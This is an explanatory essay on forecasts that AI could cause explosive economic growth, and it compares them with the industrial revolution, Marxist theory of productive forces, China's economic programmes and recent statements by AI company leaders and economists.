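# Narratives of Economic Explosion: Artificial Intelligence and the Industrial Revolution

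## What the claim of an economic explosion says

Explosive growth is a hypothetical period in which world output grows by 30 percent a year or more, compared with roughly 3 percent today. Some economists, AI researchers and heads of technology companies think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it. They often cite the industrial revolution as a precedent. From about 1760 to 1860, machinery, factories and coal-fired steam power took over work that people and animals had done in Britain. Historians dispute the dates and speed of this change. The wider idea that a new technology will multiply output and transform society once people remove the restraints on it is about two hundred years old.

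The strong form of the claim is that AI will speed up growth about tenfold, as industrialisation did. Researchers who have studied the question at length are more cautious. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI that can broadly replace human labour would raise growth by an order of magnitude, using the industrial revolution as a comparison. They estimated about even odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by the end of this century.

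People in the AI industry tend to name earlier dates. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes several of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speaks of economic growth of something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives a figure of 30 percent or more for the next decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas's own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent.

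### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same sum for the whole world. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) notes that world output also equals the number of people times their average income, because whatever buyers spend becomes somebody's income. So output can double because there are twice as many people, with nobody better off, or because the same people earn twice as much. Output per person doubles only in the second case. It is the usual rough measure of living standards, though as an average it can rise while most incomes do not.

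A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, after removing inflation. Because each year's growth builds on the last, small differences in the rate become very large over time, and the doubling time makes this easier to see. An economy of size 1 that grows at rate g has size (1 + g)^t after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

When growth rates are small, an economy's doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economy growing at 7 percent a year doubles every decade.

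| Growth per year | Doubling time | Change over 70 years | Roughly where the rate applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | about 990 years | up 5% | British output per person, 1252–1652 |
| 1% | about 70 years | 2 times | British output per person, 1850–1913 |
| 2% | about 35 years | 4 times | US output per person, last 150 years |
| 3% | about 23 years | 8 times | world output since 1900 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 95 million times | explosive growth |

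The British and American growth rates in the table are per person, while the world rate also includes population growth. Much of the debate mixes the same two measures.

One can believe in an explosion without believing that 30 percent growth would last seventy years, as in the last row. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2020) grant that basic physics rules out exponential growth forever. They take seriously the possibility that the economy follows a path like one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

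Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. Davidson notes that this would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. In 1983, a mobile phone cost $10,000 and had half an hour of talk time, and by 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken four years.

### Productivity and the labour share

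Output can rise because an economy uses more inputs, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the growth explained by extra inputs from total output growth. Suppose two thirds of income goes to labour and one third to capital (machines, buildings, computers), and that the workforce grows by 1 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent. If markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output, the extra inputs explain ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3, or about 1.7 percent more output. If output grew by 2.5 percent, the remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and better organisation, as well as any measurement errors.

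*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's yearly *Economic Report of the President*, says that growth comes mainly from TFP in countries that already have a great deal of capital. AI could raise TFP by making research and production more efficient. It could also serve as an input, if AI systems are in effect extra workers that a firm can buy.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. In rich countries, capital's share has stayed at roughly one third for a long time. A steady labour share and steady growth in output per person are called the Kaldor facts, after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) ask under what conditions AI would end both patterns.

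The labour share matters because total wages equal the labour share times output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's in-house institute, models three scenarios. In the most extreme, US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. With a fall of that size, output has to rise by a third for total wages to return to their original level.

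### A higher level, a higher rate, a rising rate

A forecast that AI will add 7 percent to GDP usually describes a one-off rise in the level of output, after which the economy grows at its old rate. Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate, for example, was a 7 percent rise over ten years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a rise of that size into an extra 0.68 percent a year for the decade, after which growth returns to its trend of 2.07 percent. The White House chapter lists eight estimates of this kind, from about 1 percent to 45 percent. Even a 45 percent rise over ten years would add less than 4 percentage points a year to growth, and only during those ten years.

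A lasting rise in the growth rate looks the same at first. If growth went up by 0.68 points and stayed there, output would again be about 7 percent above the old path after ten years. It would be 39 percent above after fifty years and nearly double after a hundred. Trammell and Korinek describe the industrial revolution as such a change, a permanent rise in world growth from near zero to somewhat over 2 percent a year.

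In another case, the growth rate itself keeps rising. If growth were 2 percent a year for a decade, 4 percent for the next, and then 8, 16 and 32 percent, output after fifty years would be about 276 times its starting value, compared with 2.7 times at a constant 2 percent. Trammell and Korinek divide this case into two types. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, the growth rate rises so fast that the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, is an example of Type II.

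A large enough one-off rise in output can look like explosive growth while it lasts. In a simple model by Erdil and Besiroglu, AI automates 90 percent of tasks and output rises a hundredfold, once. Spread evenly over ten years, that rise amounts to growth of 58 percent a year. If it takes more than about 18 years, annual growth stays below 30 percent.

### Two definitions of explosive growth

In the full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year and asks whether it will occur by 2100. The threshold is about ten times the current rate.

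Erdil and Besiroglu keep the threshold of 30 percent growth but, to exclude recoveries, measure it from the highest world output of any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it rebounded to 90 the next year, that 50 percent growth would count under Davidson's wording, but Erdil and Besiroglu would require output to exceed 130. They also require figures like those that statistical agencies in today's richest countries produce, with new products included. An AI that made life much better in ways that no agency recorded would therefore not produce explosive growth in this sense.

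Both definitions concern total world output. They leave out wages and the labour share, and they set no minimum for how long the growth must last. They also require very fast growth. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent falls well short of either definition, although it would double an economy every five to seven years. Some economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. What Davidson calls the "standard story" allows growth in rich countries to reach about 4 percent. Many current predictions fall between 4 and 30 percent.

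### The story as an argument in five steps

Different writers supply different parts of the comparison between AI and industrialisation. Put together, the parts make an argument:

1. History contains a sudden break in economic growth.
2. The break came when technology removed a limit on production.
3. What happened once can happen again, on a larger scale.
4. AI supplies the mechanism.
5. The economy changes soon, and people in general gain.

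Each step can fail separately, and the others may still hold. Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, base much of their case on growth models that also fit the distant past fairly well, but they say they would still find the basic picture persuasive if the models described economic history poorly. Someone who reasons this way can give up the first three steps and keep the fourth. A historian might fully accept the first two and think they have no bearing on AI.

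The case for a sudden break starts with how slowly output grew before it. The Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?* puts growth in world output per person at about 0.01 percent a year for nearly three thousand years up to 1750, a total gain of about a third. For Britain, Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, gives a rise from 0.07 to about 1 percent a year, or roughly fifteen times, as shown in the table above. Clancy sets out the argument in order to dispute it. There would be no break to explain if growth had risen gradually over many centuries, or if the early figures were too weak to show whether it had.

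The limit in the second step is usually land. *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, by the economist Basil Halperin, describes the older economy as Malthusian (after Thomas Malthus), meaning that when wages rose, more children survived, and population grew until wages fell back to subsistence. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that growth plausibly took off because technology let producers substitute other things for land. A real break could have another cause, such as a change in institutions, and then it would not be an example of technology lifting a limit.

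The claim that growth could speed up again is partly a plea for humility. Trammell and Korinek write that growth accelerated once and "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again". Davidson adds that if growth has already become perhaps a hundred times faster over human history, another tenfold increase is at least conceivable. This version does not depend on a theory of why growth accelerated before, so it does not require the second step. The phrase "on a larger scale" needs care, though, because Britain's fifteenfold rise added about one percentage point to annual growth, while a tenfold rise from 3 percent would add 27. The earlier acceleration may also have been a single event. Halperin presents the matter as a choice between extrapolating from the last 150 years, when growth at the frontier was a steady 2 percent, and extrapolating from the long run, in which growth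 has kept speeding up.

On this account, AI would do to labour what industry did to land. Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase it by investing output in it, as they can with machines but largely cannot with human workers. Davidson illustrates the difference with laptops. A billion excellent laptops, given to the people who could use them best, would raise world output. After ten billion, the next billion would add very little, because there would be nobody left to use them. If firms could also build AI systems that did whatever a person can do with a laptop, there would no longer be a shortage of users. Firms could then use the extra output to buy more AI workers, which would produce still more output. Whether this happens depends on how much of the work AI can take over, since a few essential tasks that still need people could hold back all the others.

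The last step joins two largely unrelated claims, one about timing and one about who benefits. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a version of both in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026). He told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect significant and rapid change, and spoke mainly about how humanity could share in the benefits, given foresight and restraint. But growth could explode in 2090 rather than 2030. It could also explode soon without benefiting most people, if the labour share fell faster than output rose. Davidson, whose work strongly influenced the debate, says explosive growth would not necessarily be good, because that depends on its effects on human welfare and the planet.

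## Productive forces: the idea that technology held back can be set free

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the best-known account of technology outgrowing the society around it, writing in the mid-nineteenth century, when railways and steamships were still new. They argued that each kind of society helps production grow up to a point and then holds it back. Governments later adopted their vocabulary, and China's leaders have used it to justify three very different economic programmes.

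### Forces and relations of production

A society's productive forces are everything it uses in production. The entry on Marx in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them into means of production, such as land and technology, and labour power, which includes workers' knowledge as well as their strength. Relations of production, called property relations in legal terms, are relations of control over these forces. In a weaving shed, the productive forces include the looms, the yarn and the weavers' skill. The relations of production cover who owns the looms, whether the weavers may leave for another employer and who keeps the cloth.

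Marx and Engels wrote in *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848) that the bourgeoisie, the class that owned the factories and trading capital, had in scarcely a hundred years created "more massive and more colossal productive forces than have all preceding generations together". They listed machinery, chemistry, steamships, railways and the electric telegraph, but gave no figures. In their account, closed guilds controlled industry under feudalism. Trade with America and Asia then created more demand than the guilds could supply, and workshops with a division of labour replaced them. When demand outgrew the workshops too, steam and machinery took over. By then, feudal property rules had become "so many fetters", and the bourgeoisie broke them.

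Marx and Engels thought capitalism was now following the same course as feudalism. Their evidence was the commercial crises that returned every few years, in which goods went unsold and factories stood idle because too much had been produced. But feudal rules stopped better methods from developing, whereas in a slump the better methods already exist and their owners cannot use them at a profit. Someone who says that society is holding a technology back may mean either problem.

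Eleven years later Marx, in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, made a general theory out of this history. In order, the argument is:

1. People enter into relations of production that suit the level their productive forces have reached.
2. These relations make up the economic structure of society, and law and politics rest on it.
3. For a time, the relations help the forces to develop.
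4. At a certain stage the forces come into conflict with the relations, which "turn into their fetters".
5. A period of social revolution begins, and sooner or later law, politics and ideas change along with the economic structure.

Marx added that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that no new order replaces it until the material conditions for the new one exist.

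### Cohen's defence of the theory

The preface asserts all this in a couple of paragraphs, with little argument. The philosopher G. A. Cohen supplied the argument in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). His central claim, the primacy thesis, is that the level of the productive forces explains the relations of production far more than the reverse. Levine and Wright criticized his argument step by step in *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980).

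The theory starts from the idea that a given level of technology is compatible with only some kinds of society. Cohen argued that workers in an economy that runs on computers could not generally be slaves, because people educated enough to operate the machines would revolt and win. He matched four types of society to the surplus each produces, meaning output beyond what the producers need to live and keep working.

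| Type of society | Surplus | Cohen's reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Without classes, early | none | there is nothing for a ruling class to take |
| With classes, before capitalism | some | producers would not choose to save and invest so little, so a ruling class takes it from them |
| Capitalist | moderately high | owners can afford to invest again and again, and the market forces them to |
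| Without classes, later | massive | nobody has to impose further sacrifices |

Compatibility alone does not show that technology comes first. Cohen himself pointed out that if advanced technology rules out slavery, slavery also rules out advanced technology. To show that technology comes first, he used what he called the development thesis, that productive forces tend to grow throughout history. He argued that people face scarcity, are clever enough to find better methods, and are rational enough to adopt and keep them. Given enough time, the forces therefore outgrow any relations that limit them. Since people will not go back to worse methods, the relations have to change, and Cohen held that the new relations are the ones best suited to further growth.

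A line in the *Manifesto* seems to contradict this. Marx and Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production, which makes capitalism the cause of technical progress. Cohen accepted this, but added that capitalism exists because it produces technical progress and would disappear if it stopped doing so. Philosophers call this a functional explanation, which explains a thing by what it does, as when a biologist says that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly.

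### What the critics said

Jon Elster, a social theorist, objected that a functional explanation needs a mechanism. Hollow bones, for example, spread because birds that had them left more offspring. It is not obvious that anything comparable removes an economic system once it stops improving technology, and Marx did not believe that a mind steers history towards that end. Cohen replied that one can know that an explanation is true before knowing how it works. Before Darwin, an atheist who saw how well animals fit their surroundings could have said, with good reason, that birds have hollow bones in order to fly.

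That seems right as a point of logic, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the historical evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the record "patchy at best". Some societies stagnated for centuries, or went backwards, without any revolution. A mechanism like Darwin's is possible in principle, where people try out new economic arrangements and the more productive ones last. But then history depends on which arrangements people happen to try, so nobody can forecast the next stage, and forecasting it was much of the point for Marx.

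Levine and Wright objected, more practically, that people may have every reason to want a change and still be unable to bring it about. A class also needs organisation, ideas and resources for the struggle, which better technology does not automatically provide. Cohen's answer was that a class able to make production thrive attracts allies from the rest of society, because everyone has a stake in thriving production. Levine and Wright thought this too convenient. They noted that under capitalism, divided labour markets and ethnic divisions can weaken workers even while their interest in change grows.

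The historian Robert Brenner reversed the order of causes. In *La base sociale du développement économique* (1990), he argued that self-interest leads people to specialise and trade, and so makes the economy grow, only where the relations of production are already capitalist. The view usually traced to Adam Smith leaves out this condition. Under feudalism, Brenner argued, self-interest kept the old system going. A peasant family with its own land did well to grow its own food first instead of relying on a market, and a lord could often gain more by taking more from the peasants than by improving the farm. In his account, capitalism was an unintended result of class conflicts and depended on the balance of power in each place. Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *History or Technological Determinism*, contrasts this account with that of the economist John Roemer, who built on Cohen's theory and described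 history as a process in which people may own fewer and fewer kinds of productive things.

Cohen's theory can accommodate part of Brenner's, since it already allows that property relations speed technology up or slow it down. But the two disagree about why feudal relations gave way, and the idea of technology held back depends heavily on which of them is right. If Cohen is right, better methods put growing pressure on society until it changes to accommodate them. If Brenner is right, there may be no such pressure, because most of the technology does not exist yet and people begin to look for it only after other events have changed what is profitable. Removing a barrier would then release very little technology unless the new arrangements also gave people a reason to invent.

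G. A. Cohen later loosened his account of what a fetter is. Few societies stop improving altogether, so he proposed that relations hold the forces back whenever output follows a lower path than it would under some other relations. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year, but would grow at 5 percent under different rules, is fettered even though it is getting richer. Another philosopher, Joshua Cohen, replied in *Minimalist Historical Materialism* that the looser version explains much less. G. A. Cohen had suggested measuring the path by the standard of living, but a change can raise the average while the worst-off lose, and the theory does not settle whether that counts as a higher path. Nobody can observe the alternative path, either. Most claims that laws or institutions are holding a technology back make this kind of comparison, so they need evidence about how the economy would do under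 other rules.

One of Cohen's predictions did come true. He wrote in 1978 that socialist revolutions in countries without a massive surplus would end in a return to capitalism. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) recounts his later view that the fall of the Soviet Union confirmed Marx's theory of history, which critics thought it had refuted. This counts in Cohen's favour, but only to a limited extent, because the Soviet system lasted about seventy years, the theory sets no date, and many people who reject Marx's view of history also expected central planning to fail.

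### A manufacturer's version

Some people who were not revolutionaries also believed that machinery would transform society. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist and an enthusiast for the factory system, defended it in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* in 1835, thirteen years before the *Manifesto*. He held that the most perfect manufacture "dispenses entirely with manual labour". He complained that people said too little about the blessings of science and instead accused it of helping rich capitalists to harass the poor.

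Ure saw the skilled craftsman as the obstacle. In a passage reproduced on the website History of Information, he described the principle of the factory as substituting "mechanical science for hand skill". Skilled labour was usually the most expensive part of handicraft production, and in his view skilled men were also self-willed and hard to manage. Factory owners would break the work into simple steps, build machines to do each step, and eventually need people only to watch the machines. Marx and Engels described the same change when they called the worker "an appendage of the machine", but they expected it to end in the overthrow of the owners, whereas Ure thought ownership was already in the right hands. The Spectator, reviewing his book in July 1835, found in him "rather too much of the appearance of a partisan".

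Ure, Marx and Engels all took the most advanced industries as their guide to the whole economy. In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, a draft named after a phrase in the *Manifesto*, the economic historian Brad DeLong estimates that since 1870 about a fifth of the world economy has become five times as productive in each period of thirty years, while the other four fifths have improved by about 25 percent. Average productivity therefore doubles every thirty years (⅕ × 5 + ⅘ × 1.25 = 2), which is growth of about 2.3 percent a year. Whole trades can disappear within a working life, as Marx and Engels saw, while the economy grows at less than a tenth of the explosive rate.

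### China: the Great Leap Forward

"Unleashing" productive forces can mean inventing better methods, mobilising more people and materials, or changing the institutions that govern how people use what they have. Marx's theory does not separate these meanings, because it expects new technology and new institutions to develop together. Chinese governments since 1949 have tried these approaches in different combinations.

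In November 1957 Mao Zedong announced that China would overtake Britain in steel output within fifteen years. The Great Leap Forward, which began the next year, was an attempt to do this mainly with labour, since China had few modern machines. The government merged about 740,000 farm collectives into some 26,000 people's communes, whose officials could send workers wherever they wanted. It also aimed to double steel output in one year, from 5.35 to 10.7 million tonnes. Tens of millions of people left the fields to smelt iron in small home-made furnaces.

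Officials reported 11 million tonnes of steel for 1958, of which about 3 million were useless. They also exaggerated the harvest, and the state based its share of the grain on the exaggerated figures. Actual grain output fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to about 144 million in 1960. Estimates of famine deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. On official figures, GDP shrank by 27 percent in 1961 alone. In a 2005 study, the economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attributed 61 percent of the fall in grain output to two policies: moving labour and other resources out of farming, and taking so much grain that the remaining farm workers were too hungry to work well.

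Unleashing here meant mobilising people to work harder and in greater numbers, but their methods were often worse than the old ones, and they left food production for work that produced scrap. The communes were also new relations of production, introduced long before the country had the technology that Marx thought they required. A follower of Cohen can therefore count the disaster as evidence for the theory. But Marxist vocabulary did little to prevent the disaster, because leaders could use the same terms to defend opposite policies. Levine and Wright recall that the Soviet Union had collectivised its farms by force to develop the productive forces. In the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of the 1960s and 1970s, the slogan was "politics in command", and the apparent aim was to transform social relations even if production suffered.

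### China: the reforms after 1978

After Mao's death, the leadership under Deng Xiaoping reformed institutions first. From the end of the 1970s, farming households contracted plots from the communes. The land remained collectively owned, but households could keep or sell whatever was left after delivering a fixed quota to the state. The economist Justin Yifu Lin found in 1992 that crop output had risen by 42 percent between 1978 and 1984, and that the switch to household farming explained almost half of the rise. Higher state prices for crops and more fertiliser also helped. The fields, and largely the farmers and tools, stayed the same, which makes this one of the clearest historical cases of productive forces held back by the relations of production.

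The government later opened special zones to foreign firms, let villages and private owners run factories, and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Deng described reform in Marx's terms, arguing on a tour of southern China in 1992 that revolution had liberated the productive forces and that reform liberated them too.

According to official figures, the economy grew by almost 10 percent a year on average from 1978 to 2010, with a peak of about 15 percent in 1984. It doubled roughly every seven years and was about twenty times as large by the end of the period. Some economists think the official figures are a percentage point or two too high, but even with that correction, few countries have grown so fast for so long. The official average is still only about a third of the rate that counts as explosive.

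China could also use methods that other countries had already developed, such as the container port, the assembly line and the synthetic fertiliser plant. Xiaodong Zhu, an economist who surveyed the country's growth in 2012, estimated that its output per person rose from one fortieth of the American level in 1978 to almost one fifth about three decades later. He traced most of the growth to rising productivity rather than to investment. Workers also moved to jobs in which they produced more, and agriculture's share of employment fell from about 70 percent in 1978 to 37 percent in 2010.

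Subtracting the growth of the leading economy gives a crude estimate of how much of this growth was catching up. Chinese output per person rose by more than 8 percent a year, and American output per person has long risen by about 2 percent, so by this measure roughly three quarters of China's growth was catching up. The estimate overstates the role of borrowed technology, because it also counts the new roads, machines and buildings that a poor country has to build or buy. But it does show why the reforms are a weak precedent for very fast growth at the frontier. The new institutions let people adopt a large stock of proven methods, and a country that already uses the best methods has no such stock left to adopt.

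### China: "new quality productive forces"

Chinese leaders now face that problem. World Bank economists estimated that China's TFP growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after. In September 2023, on a visit to the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, President Xi Jinping began to speak of "new quality productive forces". In January 2024 he explained to the Communist Party's Politburo that the phrase refers to production led by innovation rather than by ever more labour, capital and energy, and that its hallmark is a large rise in TFP. Xi also called for new relations of production to match, including changes in how the state manages science, education and markets.

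AI is central to the programme. In March 2024 the government launched "AI Plus" to bring AI into the rest of the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the use of AI agents and devices with built-in AI to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The stated purpose is a revolutionary leap in the productive forces and a deep change in the relations of production. This is the sequence Marx set out in his 1859 preface, with AI in the role steam had in the Industrial Revolution.

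Invention matters much more here than it did in the two earlier programmes. Mobilisation continues, with the state directing credit and subsidies to the industries it favours, and the institutional changes are so far the vaguest part. The targets measure how widely people use AI, not how much more they produce with it, so firms could reach 90 percent with little gain in productivity, much as the communes met their quota with bad steel. The government does not assume an explosion in its own growth plans. Its target for GDP growth was around 5 percent in both 2024 and 2025, about half the average of the reform decades.

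## How the story is told about artificial intelligence

China's government and the heads of the leading Western AI companies expect AI to transform production as steam once did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out his version in three long essays between October 2024 and June 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI writes shorter posts on his blog, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind mostly makes the comparison in interviews. All three expect AI to change the economy very quickly, but they disagree about how large the change will be, what will slow it down and whether there will be a sudden break.

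### How much and how soon

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster. "Ten times faster" is fairly clear, since it turns a century into a decade, but he did not say how he was measuring size, or whether he meant output. Suppose he meant output per person, and that it doubled in Britain between 1760 and 1860, a rise of 100 percent. Over a decade, a change ten times bigger could mean a rise of 1,000 percent, which requires growth of 27 percent a year, or ten doublings, which require growth of 100 percent a year.

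Amodei is more exact, but his best-known figure concerns biology. His *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The 5 to 10 years begin once such a system exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* said such a system was likely if AI kept improving with added computing power for "a year or two longer".

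Amodei reached the tenfold figure by looking at how biologists make discoveries. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and some could have been made much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits discovery, so that a great deal more talent would raise the rate tenfold. He doubts a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The examples suggest that talent matters a lot, but they are little help in deciding whether the right number is ten or three. Amodei himself calls the tenfold figure a guess.

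He was more cautious about economic growth. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years at 20 percent multiplies income by 6.2, to about $12,400, which is close to China's roughly $13,000. Five years gives only about $5,000, and both results assume that the 20 percent is growth per person. He cited as precedent the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year, and much of that growth, as in China, came from catching up with richer countries. The essay therefore does not forecast explosive growth for the world.

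Amodei later raised his estimate. In his January 2026 essay, he described sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year as plausible, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*.

Altman (2025) gave dates for AI progress but hardly any calculations. He opened *The Gentle Singularity*, a post from that June, by announcing that "the takeoff has started". He expected 2026 to bring AI systems that work out new insights, 2027 to bring robots that do tasks in the real world, and the 2030s to be "wildly different from any time that has come before". The closest he came to quantifying the speedup was to say that progress would be quite different if AI let people do ten years of research in one year, or in one month.

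Yet Altman also denies that there will be a break. He describes technological progress as one smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Exponential curves do look like this, but only because their percentage growth rate is constant, so an economy on such a curve would not be exploding. The image makes the future seem less alarming, but it fits poorly with his claim that the rate of progress will keep accelerating.

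### What would drive the change, and what would slow it

In these accounts, AI drives growth mainly by doing research, including research on AI. Altman adds two more feedback loops: income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots build more robots. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then run the mines, lorries and factories needed to make more. The robots would make labour an input that can be accumulated, for physical work as well as office work.

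Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than many people imagine. He compares it to an air force that has plenty of pilots and too few planes. When intelligence is abundant, other things limit progress. Cells grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people are slow to change their laws and habits. He thinks AI will find ways around many of these limits over time, though never around the laws of physics. Much of the economic theory on explosive growth concerns this disagreement about how much scarce things hold back abundant ones.

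Where the limit is a law or an institution, Amodei's argument resembles Marx's account of fetters. He wrote in June 2026 that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. A flood of good drugs designed by AI would overload that system. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, which is some evidence of how approval could go under other rules. In 2024 he made a similar argument about the whole economy, writing that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense" once AI is cheap and broadly effective. Marx expected a revolution at this point, whereas Amodei calls for a broad conversation about how to organise the economy.

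### Who loses, and what history they cite

Altman grants that "whole classes of jobs" will go away, but says the world will be getting richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. His reason for thinking people will cope is a remark in brackets that "job change after the industrial revolution is a good recent example", with no dates, wages or places. People who lived through industrialisation were less confident. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes two fears that go back to that period: that machines would replace workers and widen inequality, at least for a time, and that routine factory work would dehumanise the people who did it. Historians still dispute how long British wages took to catch up with output.

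Amodei takes both fears seriously and has become gloomier about jobs. In 2024 he thought people would stay useful for some time, because if AI did 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent would become more valuable and keep almost everyone employed. He expected this to end in the long run, but took comfort that civilisation had "successfully navigated" earlier shifts from hunting to farming, feudalism and industry, though he did not say who had benefited from them. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the arrival of powerful AI a turbulent "rite of passage" for humanity. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports the forecast that drew most of the headlines, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within one to five years. Kahn found the proposed remedies more newsworthy, above all a progressive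 tax that might target AI companies in particular.

By June 2026 Amodei was warning that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", with lasting job losses and a need for long-term income support. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published that month, treats growth as the easy part and sharing the gains as the central problem. A month later the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Hassabis says that society must distribute the gains fairly, and calls this a political question.

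None of the three relies much on economic history. Amodei's June essay mentions the industrial revolution once in its opening, alongside nuclear weapons, as a technology that changed every area of policy. His evidence for fast change is the record of AI itself. For example, in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the large AI companies. Evidence that industrialisation was slow would therefore do little to weaken his forecast, though it would do considerably more to weaken Altman's assurance that people will adapt.

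Other writers rely more heavily on the history. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* divides the past into a stone age, an agricultural age and an industrial age, with annual growth of under a hundredth of a percent, a fraction of a percent and a few percent respectively. It argues that if the pattern continues, a fourth age will bring double-digit growth, and that AI is the best candidate to start it, though the pattern consists of only two transitions. *The Cognitive Revolution*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, calls AI agents that write code "our Spinning Jennies", after the spinning machine of the 1760s, and describes the automobile as the industrial revolution's ultimate innovation. But the first practical cars date from the 1880s, a generation after the industrial revolution is usually said to have ended.

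### The same comparison as a warning

In July 2026 economists used the comparison to call for preparation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement of fewer than a hundred words, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham and signed by more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories state that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and in far less time. They list large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities, and call for research and for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories, including Paul Krugman on the left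 and Niall Ferguson on the right.

| Source | Size of the change | Timetable | Who loses | History cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10; at best 20% growth in poor countries | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | most workers, in the long run | East Asian growth; farming, feudalism, industry |
| Amodei, June 2026 | extremely rapid growth, no figure | powerful AI in a year or two, if scaling continues | many workers, perhaps for good | the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons, in passing |
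| Altman, 2025 | no figure for growth | robots in 2027, great change in the 2030s | whole classes of jobs | job change after the industrial revolution, in brackets |
| Hassabis, 2025 | ten times the industrial revolution | perhaps ten times as fast | depends on politics | the industrial revolution, as a yardstick |
| Economists' statement, 2026 | larger than the industrial revolution | radically more powerful AI within ten years | displaced workers | the industrial revolution, as a yardstick |

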